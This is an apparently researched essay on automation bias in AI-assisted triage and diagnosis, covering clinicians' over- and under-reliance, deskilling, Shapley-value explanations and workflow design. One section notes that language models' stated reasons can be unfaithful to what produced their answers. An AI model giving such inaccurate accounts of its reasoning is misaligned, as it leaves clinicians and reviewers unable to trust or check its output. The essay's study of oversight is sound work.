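A triage nurse may be listening to a patient, typing and watching the waiting room at once. When a triage level appears on the screen, that decision looks settled and her attention goes elsewhere. A small eye-tracking study of breast screening shows this effect. Ten NHS readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review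 of AI in diagnosis. With the prompts, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In triage, a second check that raises no alert can cause the same kind of omission error.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't look at easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the software anyway. In the example of the woman with abdominal pain, a nurse who accepts level 3 without looking at the heart rate of 120 shows the weak form. A nurse who measured the heart rate herself and still accepts level 3 may be showing the strong form, and displaying the number again would not help her much.

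Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to judge 21 recommendations in turn. Clinicians who trusted one recommendation more also tended to trust the next one more, even though they learned after every case whether the advice had been right.

Triage nurses rarely get that feedback. The patient leaves the desk within minutes, and if level 3 was wrong, someone else usually finds out. Many of the tool's errors therefore look like further successes to the nurse. The dangerous errors are also rare. Suppose 25 of every 1,000 arrivals are critically ill and the tool misses a fifth of them. A nurse who triages 40 patients a shift would encounter one of these misses about once every five shifts.

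Checking a recommendation takes time, and people defer more when checking is harder, according to research reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026). An endoscopist can check a highlighted polyp by looking at the spot. A nurse who doubts a recommendation of "level 3" has to reconsider the complaint, the history, the vital signs and the resources the patient will need, which amounts to doing the triage again. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study from China, reports that nurses have three to five minutes per patient. If a proper check takes as long as triage without the software, a hospital that bought the software to save time is in effect relying on nurses not to check properly.

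Responsibility is the hardest of the four to measure. A nurse who overrides a correct recommendation is visibly at fault, whereas one who accepts a wrong recommendation shares responsibility with the vendor and the hospital that chose the product. She may also expect the doctor to catch the error later. The nurses in the Chinese interviews recognised the value and risks of AI triage but had only a vague idea of their own responsibilities when using it.

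Clinicians can over-rely on human advice too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert. Unlike a human expert, though, software advises on every patient.

### What happened when the advice was wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. The radiologists believed that an AI system had made the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

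| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated most of the mammograms wrongly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

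The table compares radiologists' readings after wrong suggestions with their readings after right ones, but doesn't include readings made without a suggestion. Right suggestions presumably helped, so the gap overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt the radiologists compared with working alone.

Training in AI use did not prevent over-reliance either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

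The physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If the scores average all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the second group scored about 23 points lower on the altered cases, before adjustment.

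The training may still have helped. All 44 physicians in the trial had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. But a hospital can't assume that a course of this kind, which is longer than most triage nurses are likely to get, will be enough.

Two German analyses of wound assessment included many more nurses. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians whether photographs showed maceration, the softening of skin that stays wet. The participants judged six photographs without a recommendation and then six with one. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had told the participants that this could happen.

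On average, nurses agreed with 39% of the wrong recommendations and physicians with 38%, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. Participants without certified wound care training, who have the most to gain from such a tool, agreed with 46%, compared with 29% for those with the training. Participants who thought the system more useful also agreed with more of its errors.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, covers 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the recommendation was correct, and correspondingly lower when it was wrong. For someone with even odds of being right, a tenfold increase in the odds would raise the chance of a correct decision from 50% to about 91%. People who had done well without the AI had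 2.4 times the odds of a correct decision, but the quality of the recommendation mattered more than any measured characteristic of the person receiving it.

Introducing the AI had no clear overall effect on accuracy in that study because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The balance depends on how often the advice is wrong, so a tool with fewer errors could do better.

### How much of the agreement the software causes

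A nurse who accepts a wrong triage level recommended by the system might have chosen it anyway, so measuring automation bias requires subtracting the errors that clinicians would have made without the system.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study in which thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to take place with or without an AI assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. In the unassisted consultations, the assistant still ran in the background, hidden from the doctors, so its diagnoses could be compared with theirs in both groups. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's.

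| Assistant's suggestion | Match when hidden | Match when visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | 18 points |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | 16 points |

Doctors who could not see the assistant's suggestion still made the same mistake as the assistant 40% of the time, so the 57% figure alone would greatly overstate the software's influence. Wrong suggestions also seem to have swayed doctors about as much as right ones, as one would expect if the doctors could not tell them apart. The numbers are small, though, and the difference for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant. After adjustment, the plausible range ran from a 3-point decrease in these mistakes to a 37-point increase.

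The assistant still helped overall. After adjustment, doctors included a correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in about 75% of assisted consultations and 62% of unassisted ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, the doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant.

That last result is tentative because the researchers defined an easy case as one that the unassisted doctors usually got right, which biases the comparison in their favour. It is still plausible, because advice can add little where clinicians rarely err on their own, and it can still mislead them. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and the system ran on GPT-4o models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

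### What is known about nurses judging urgency

No published experiment appears to have given working triage nurses wrong acuity levels and measured how often they accepted them. A hospital would want this evidence most, and the experiment could be run in departments that already use AI triage. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports a 2025 survey of nine emergency departments in Shanghai where nurses had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. But the survey examined what makes nurses willing to use the system, not how they respond to its errors.

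The closest experiment is by Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review the cases of 10 past patients and rate, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that each was heading for an emergency. The cases came from intensive care, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. Participants worked with no AI, with a predicted risk, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

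Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. The most misleading predictions worsened it by more than 100%, even when the highlighted data did not support those predictions. The percentages are changes on the researchers' own performance scale, so they cannot be converted into mistakes per hundred patients. As in triage, participants judged urgency from vital signs and other data, but almost all of them were students and they never met the patient.

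Choudhury and colleagues studied more qualified nurses, but the task was less similar to triage. Participants accepted or rejected a diagnosis and recommendation for a fictional patient, and they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). On average, they rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in the correct ones on a seven-point scale. They often seem to have sensed that something was off, but lower trust did not reliably lead them to reject the recommendation. A hospital therefore can't learn how often its nurses follow a triage tool's mistakes by asking them how much they trust it.

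This study has several weaknesses. The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify their credentials. ChatGPT drafted the cases, though a physician reviewed them. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which slightly lowers the acceptance rate.

### Why real triage could be better or worse

The error rates in these experiments were far higher than a hospital should tolerate. The advice was wrong for 12 of 40 test mammograms, for half of the wound photographs, and in 11 of the 21 recommendations that Choudhury and colleagues used. Researchers need many errors to get a result from a few dozen people, but frequent errors can also make participants suspicious. A nurse whose tool has been right all week may be less alert than a radiologist who has just seen several odd suggestions in a row.

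Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the problem. No real patient would suffer if a participant was careless. A photograph or written case also contains less information than a patient in person, and a triage nurse can see that someone is grey and sweating whatever the software recommends. The errors researchers choose may be more or less believable than those of a real product.

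The experiments are therefore good evidence that clinicians at every level of experience are susceptible to over-reliance. They don't give a reliable estimate of how often triage nurses accept wrong triage levels, so a hospital should not use 50% or 80% as a forecast in its risk assessment.

### A more accurate tool can leave clinicians worse at catching errors

A more accurate tool is usually safer, but a nurse who sees fewer errors may also look for them less. The following invented example covers 1,000 patients and three versions of a tool. It leaves out cases in which the nurse overrides a correct triage level.

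| Version | Wrong recommendations | Share the nurses catch | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 80% accurate | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| First upgrade, 90% accurate | 100 | 15% | 15 | 85 |
| Second upgrade, 96% accurate | 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |

The first upgrade halves the tool's errors, but more errors reach patients because the nurses have almost stopped checking. The second upgrade makes patients much safer than they were at the start, even though the nurses now catch only one error in ten. If the tool then develops a fault, such as missing blood pressure readings, the nurses are unlikely to notice.

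The number of errors that reach patients is the number of wrong recommendations multiplied by the share that nurses miss. When an upgrade halves the wrong recommendations, more errors reach patients only if that share more than doubles, as it did in the table's example, from 40% to 85%. The share cannot double if nurses already miss more than half of the errors. The risk that an upgrade will let more errors through is therefore greatest in departments where nurses check well.

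How much reliance grows with accuracy is uncertain. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) collects results from three experiments in which members of the public used software to predict the outcome of speed dates. In one, people agreed with the software about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate.

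If people had followed wrong predictions at those same rates, they would have caught a smaller share of the better software's errors (18% instead of 25%), but the errors they accepted would still have fallen from 30 in 100 predictions (0.75 × 40) to about 4 (0.82 × 5). However, a few trials in one sitting can't show what happens after months of correct outputs, and choosing a date is not much like triage.

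Tajima uses these results to estimate that a tool for inexperienced nurses doing complex tasks must be about 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%. A hospital should not adopt that figure as a purchasing standard, because Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and the model assumed the effects of experience and complexity instead of estimating them from nurses' decisions. The model also counts every error equally, although wrongly assigning one patient with sepsis to level 3 matters more than wrongly assigning several patients with sprained ankles to level 4.

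### When clinicians ignore correct advice

Over-reliance gets more attention than under-reliance, but advice cannot help patients if nobody follows it. The best evidence of under-reliance comes from a randomised trial on real emergency calls in Copenhagen, where 70% of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics. The trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), tested software that listened to each call and estimated every second whether the patient was in cardiac arrest.

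When the estimated probability of cardiac arrest passed a threshold, the software randomly displayed or hid a conspicuous alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. The main analysis covered the 654 calls in which the probability passed the threshold and a national registry later confirmed an arrest.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. Chance could easily explain the difference. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised it. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though the correct alert was on the screen.

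The alerts may still have had an effect. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true difference between 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better. The researchers sized the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, which was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests. They recognised only 77.5% of all arrests, but that figure includes arrests the software missed, for which no alert would have appeared.

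The dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were real arrests, so a dispatcher who dismissed an alert was usually right. The dispatchers' own suspicions were correct 55.8% of the time. After enough false alarms, people learn to discount all alerts, including correct ones.

According to Blomberg and colleagues, if the dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have identified 54 more arrests over the 16 months and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, or 2.7% more ambulances overall. Many services would consider this worthwhile, because a caller who is told to start chest compressions can keep someone alive until help arrives. But a dispatcher handling one call cannot see this trade-off, so the service has to decide on it in advance and explain to dispatchers why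 an alert deserves a response even though most alerts are false. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given the dispatchers more education.

Sometimes clinicians are right to ignore the software. Sánchez cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had been using. About 88% of the model's alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so a nurse who had learned to distrust it would have been reacting sensibly.

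Clinicians can also fail to benefit from software that performs much better than they do. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why access helped so little, but the physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

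The same group of people can make both kinds of error. The participants who accepted half of the wrong recommendations in the study by Choudhury and colleagues also rejected about one in six of the correct ones. In triage, the nurses who agreed least with TriageGO did worse than the software would have done alone. Simply urging nurses to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong recommendations but reject more correct ones.

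### Losing the skill to work without the tool

Over-reliance matters most when the software is wrong or unavailable, and long use may leave clinicians less able to cope at those times. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible bowel growths. The researchers looked only at procedures done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

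Among patients examined without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI came into routine use and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. This is worrying in such experienced endoscopists, but it does not prove that AI eroded their skill. The season or the mix of patients could have changed, and once AI was in routine use, the patients examined without it may have differed from those examined before. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last.

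The same technology improves detection while it is in use, raising the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for such a gain if the tool is nearly always available. That condition was not met in the Copenhagen trial, where the software processed only about three-quarters of the emergency calls because its servers were overloaded.

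No comparable study of triage nurses seems to exist, and nurses might even learn from the software. Blomberg and colleagues suspected that dispatchers had learned from earlier alerts and then performed better on calls where the alert was hidden. Similarly, a triage nurse who repeatedly sees level 2 recommended for a pattern she used to overlook might learn to recognise it herself.

New nurses face a different problem because they have no triage skill to lose yet. Liu and colleagues use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI before they have learned to reason through cases themselves. A nurse who has always had a recommended level on the screen may never have worked through the four ESI decision points under pressure. She could perform well for months, and the gap in her skills would show only when the software went down on a busy night.

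## Explaining a triage recommendation so that it can be checked

Regulators and researchers often propose explanations as a remedy for over-reliance, reasoning that a nurse who can see why the software recommended level 3 should be able to tell when level 3 is wrong. Experiments only partly support this idea. It is also ambiguous, because people use the word "explanation" for answers to three different questions.

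| Question | Who needs the answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work in general? | Staff who choose, approve and monitor the tool | The vendor's documentation and the hospital's own tests |
| Why did it give this patient this level? | The triage nurse at the time, and the patient or a reviewer afterwards | A calculation on this patient's data |
| Why did the clinician decide as they did? | The next clinician, the patient and any reviewer | The clinician |

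*A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between the first two for a model that predicts admission at triage. It ranks the inputs that matter most across all patients, and separately breaks down the prediction for one patient. The overall ranking is useful to a buyer but not to a nurse checking a single recommendation. For example, age might head the list but have little to do with why a 28-year-old received level 2.

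Confusing the software's reasons with the clinician's can do harm. For the woman with abdominal pain, the software might recommend level 2 because her blood pressure is low, while the nurse chooses level 2 because a missed period suggests an ectopic pregnancy. If only the software's reason goes into the chart, the doctor does not learn what the nurse suspected.

### How Shapley values divide up a risk score

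TriageGO explains individual recommendations using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players. *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, a paper on detecting sepsis, describes the inputs to a medical prediction as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

Suppose a simplified model estimates the woman's risk of emergency surgery from her heart rate, blood pressure and main complaint. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the average patient's risk is 1% and hers is 8%, so the task is to divide the 7-percentage-point difference among the three inputs.

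The software first works out what the model would predict from only some of a patient's data. It replaces the rest with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions.

| Inputs taken from this patient | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Heart rate | 2% |
| Blood pressure | 3% |
| Complaint | 2% |
| Heart rate and blood pressure | 5% |
| Heart rate and complaint | 4% |
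| Blood pressure and complaint | 5% |
| All three | 8% |

Her blood pressure adds 2 percentage points if it is added first (from 1% to 3%) but 4 if it is added last (from 4% to 8%), because in this model low blood pressure adds more when the patient also has a fast heart rate and abdominal pain. No order is the right one, so the method averages the blood pressure's contribution over all possible orders.

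| Order in which the inputs are added | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, blood pressure, complaint | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Heart rate, complaint, blood pressure | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Blood pressure, heart rate, complaint | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Blood pressure, complaint, heart rate | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Complaint, heart rate, blood pressure | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Complaint, blood pressure, heart rate | 3 | 3 | 1 |
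| Average (the Shapley value) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The three values add up to 7, as they must. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so real software uses shortcuts.

### From the numbers to a sentence

TriageGO converts the Shapley values into natural language for each patient, according to Levin and colleagues. Jeremiah Hinson, one of the tool's developers, says that the nurse sees "the major drivers of the prediction", in an interview for Brooks's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. For this woman, the sentence might be:

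"Level 2: raised risk of emergency surgery because of low blood pressure (92), fast heart rate (120) and abdominal pain."

A sentence is probably the right format for triage. The review by Hong and colleagues found that clinicians consider technical charts a burden and prefer plain-language summaries that match clinical guidelines. The nurse can also check this sentence quickly. If she retakes the blood pressure and gets 122, she knows the recommendation relied on a bad reading.

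The sentence does not show how close the decision was. An 8% risk is well above a 5% threshold, but a patient at 5.1% could get the same wording. Vendors rarely publish their thresholds. However, *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (Teeple, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives one for the version of TriageGO studied, in which a 15% risk of either critical illness or an emergency procedure led to level 1.

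A Shapley value also does not show what would have happened if an input had been different. Anyone who wants to know what would have changed the triage level has to run the model again. In the first table, the estimate with the woman's heart rate and complaint but other patients' blood pressures is 4%, which is too low for level 2. Subtracting the Shapley value for blood pressure, 3 points, from her estimated risk would instead give 5%, which is just enough for level 2.

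In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, heart specialists and their colleagues liked these "what-if" explanations but found them too complex and slow for routine use. They preferred Shapley charts by default, with the option to open the what-if version when a prediction looked doubtful. That arrangement would suit a reviewer, or someone answering a patient's later question, better than staff at a busy triage desk.

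### What the sentence leaves out

The sentence describes the model's calculation, not the cause of the patient's illness. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, makes this point about Shapley values and similar methods, and adds that their explanations can be unstable. Confusing the calculation with the cause could be dangerous in triage. If a nurse gives the woman fluids and her blood pressure rises to 110, the model's estimate of her risk will fall, but she may still be bleeding.

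Missing data are harder to notice. TriageGO takes medical history from the problem list in the electronic record, where a condition nobody has entered looks the same as one the patient does not have. Teeple and colleagues found that about 30% of patients at Johns Hopkins had no active problems listed when they arrived. When they reran the model with the lists from the end of each visit, the AUC rose by 0.027 to 0.058, depending on the outcome and patient group. Some of that gain may come from conditions that developed after triage.

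AUC improved by about the same amount for Black and White patients. But 24.1% of Black patients still had an empty list at the end of the visit, compared with 20.4% of White patients. The updated lists may therefore have been less complete for Black patients, and the test may have missed part of the problem.

Hinson told Brooks that the model can detect when a patient has no history at all and is then less certain. That would not help when the history lists asthma but omits a recent heart operation. An explanation should therefore state which inputs raised the risk estimate, which vital signs are missing and whether the history is empty.

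The nurse also has information that the model lacks. The Emergency Nurses Association advises that appearance, effort of breathing, pulse quality and skin may be enough to show that a patient needs lifesaving treatment. None of these is an input to TriageGO, so even an accurate explanation of its recommendation would omit them.

Even a nurse who spots an error may be unable to correct it fully. According to Hinson, most hospitals that use TriageGO let nurses move only one level up or down from the recommendation. If the program recommends level 4 for someone who should be at level 2, the nurse can only change it to level 3, however good the explanation is, unless the hospital removes the limit.

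### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

The best-known early test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of sudden respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw image explanations, which highlighted the features behind each prediction.

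Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that changed.

| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 points better | 4.4 points better |
| Biased | 11.3 points worse | 9.1 points worse |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance (the plausible range is from a further loss of 3 points to a gain of 7). Yet the fault was visible on the screen, because the highlights marked irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Participants either did not recognise what the highlights meant or did not act on it.

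Explanations in words might be easier to use than highlighted images. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnosis followed, when the explanation was also wrong |
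|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses just as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

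Some of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it gave its reasoning in steps. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for this, but the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The 30.4% figure for step-by-step reasoning also comes from only four cases that GPT-4 got wrong.

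The result for the list is more worrying, although the percentages are not strictly comparable because GPT-4's errors fell on different cases in each format. A list of five may look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth possibility. The FDA's guidance favours software that offers several options over software that offers one, so vendors have a legal reason to choose the format that did worst here.

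Triage nurses would also have less time to use such reasoning than the radiologists, who had no time limit. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which takes most of a minute to read, and triage itself may last only two or three minutes.

Shapley-style explanations have not done much better. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe doses of two drugs. Adding a simple display of the most important inputs influenced the doses no more than the AI's suggestion alone. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions, so a staff survey is a poor way to evaluate the explanations.

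*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with Shapley values. A persuasive explanation could make matters worse when the recommended triage level is wrong, though a vendor might present the greater acceptance as a success. A hospital should list explanations in its hazard log as protection against automation bias only if it has tested them with wrong recommendations.

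### When a language model gives its own reasons

Shapley values come from running the model repeatedly, so they are tied to the calculation that produced the recommendation. A language model's stated reason is more generated text. The model writes "level 3 because the vital signs are stable" a piece at a time, basing each piece on the patient's notes and the text so far. A reason written after the level cannot have produced it. When the reasoning comes first, it can affect the level, but so can details in the notes that the reasoning leaves out.

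Researchers call an explanation unfaithful when it does not reflect what produced the answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite work that found language models' explanations unfaithful and therefore of little help in checking the models' reasoning. In their own experiment, GPT-4 sometimes gave the right diagnosis with a wrong explanation. These errors evidently did not deter radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning. They accepted 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was also right.

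The bias test that changes only the description of a patient can also show that a stated reason is unfaithful. If the stated reason for level 3 is stable vital signs, but the recommendation changes to level 2 when "drug-seeking" is deleted from the note, that reason was at best incomplete. The test detects only influences that someone thinks to check, so passing it does not prove that a stated reason is faithful.

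The hospital should keep the model's stated reason word for word, because it may have influenced the nurse. But the record should label it as text shown to the nurse, not as the cause of the recommendation. A reviewer investigating the cause may have to rerun the model several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

The same caution applies if a vendor uses a language model to turn Shapley values into sentences. Even if the values are sound, the hospital should check that each sentence names the inputs with the largest values and adds nothing else.

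### Explanation or proven accuracy

The usual argument for requiring explanations is that clinicians cannot responsibly act on advice they don't understand. The review *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* argues that staff must be able to understand and trust a recommendation before they use it in patient care. The law also favors explanations, since FDA's fourth criterion and the European rights to an explanation both depend on someone being able to give reasons for a result.

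Understanding a tool is different from trusting it. Participants in Jabbour's study were given explanations and still followed a biased model, and an explanation that increases trust in a bad tool is harmful. Most clinicians could not describe how a blood oxygen monitor calculates its reading, but they rely on it because other people have tested it.

Some people argue that hospitals should demand proof of accuracy rather than explanations. Medicine has long used drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, if trials showed they worked. By the same reasoning, a triage tool shown to catch more critically ill patients should be used even if nobody can explain its individual recommendations.

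Few triage tools have been proven in trials, and even good trial results would describe only average performance. They would not show that a particular patient's blood pressure had failed to reach the software, but an explanation that lists the inputs would. Patients can also reasonably ask why they waited three hours, and telling them that the tool is 90% accurate does not explain the wait.

Accuracy should take priority over explanation, because an explanation cannot make up for a tool that is often wrong, and there is only weak evidence that explanations help clinicians catch errors. Hospitals should still require a short explanation with each recommendation, limited to facts the nurse can check in a few seconds: the inputs, anything missing, the main factors and the threshold.

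### One decision explained to the nurse and to the patient

Patients need different content and probably prefer words to charts. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations on members of the public and medical students. The results suggested that a preference for text mattered more than the method used to produce the explanation. The study measured how well people felt they understood the explanations, which may differ from how well they actually understood them.

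The two examples below use the invented figures for the woman with abdominal pain, whom the nurse placed at level 2. The nurse would see this before deciding:

> The recommended level is 2. The patient's estimated risk of emergency surgery is 8%, and level 2 starts at 5%. The main factors are her systolic blood pressure of 92, heart rate of 120 and abdominal pain. The system received all vital signs at 14:02. She has no medical history on file, which may mean that nobody has recorded it. The recommendation does not consider her appearance, possible pregnancy, or anything she has told you beyond the main complaint.

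The patient's version starts with the nurse's reason, because the nurse made the decision. The hospital can give this explanation only if she wrote her reason down:

> The nurse gave you level 2, the second most urgent of five levels, because she was worried that you might be bleeding inside. Your blood pressure was low, your heart was beating fast and your last period was eight weeks ago. A computer program also recommended level 2, mainly because of your blood pressure, heart rate and abdominal pain. It had no information about your last period. When we ran it again with a normal blood pressure, it recommended level 3. The nurse was free to disagree with the program.

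## Arranging the work so that the clinician still judges

Explanations do little to help clinicians reject wrong advice, so a hospital also has to decide when the nurse sees the recommendation, what she must do to depart from it, and who can overrule her. The experiments below tested some of these arrangements, mostly with doctors reading images or written cases. None involved triage, where nurses assign acuity levels to arriving patients.

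### Before or after the first judgement

If the recommended level appears while the nurse is still taking the history, she can use it immediately, but she may stop looking for reasons to disagree. The software can instead hide it until she has entered her own level. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people commit to an answer, or at least wait, before they see the software's advice.

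Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. Their participants were members of the public answering questions about food, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. In medical education, "cognitive forcing" instead means teaching people to check their own reasoning for bias. Sherbino and colleagues found such teaching ineffective in a 2014 controlled trial, so a hospital should build the pause into the software rather than rely on telling nurses to check their reasoning.

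People who commit to an answer first can still be misled by bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 736 case questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But when wrong advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians resisted it only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without such a citation.

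The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also judged first. Their final judgements still moved towards the AI's advice, regardless of how accurate the system was. Time pressure made the advice more influential, which is a concern for triage. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how much judging first helped.

Someone who has committed to an answer may also defend it too long. Without a supporting citation, the physicians in the first study adopted correct advice only 34% of the time. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which tested decision support for medical emergencies under a countdown clock, participants submitted 69 wrong answers after a correct recommendation had appeared. But several participants said that seeing a recommendation that differed from their first decision had made them reconsider it.

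On balance, a hospital should ask the nurse for a triage level before showing her the software's recommendation. She has to choose one anyway, so the extra work is small. She keeps practising triage, and the hospital can see which decisions the software changed. The main weakness is that a hurried nurse can enter 3 for everyone just to reveal the recommendation. Patients who need lifesaving treatment should bypass the software.

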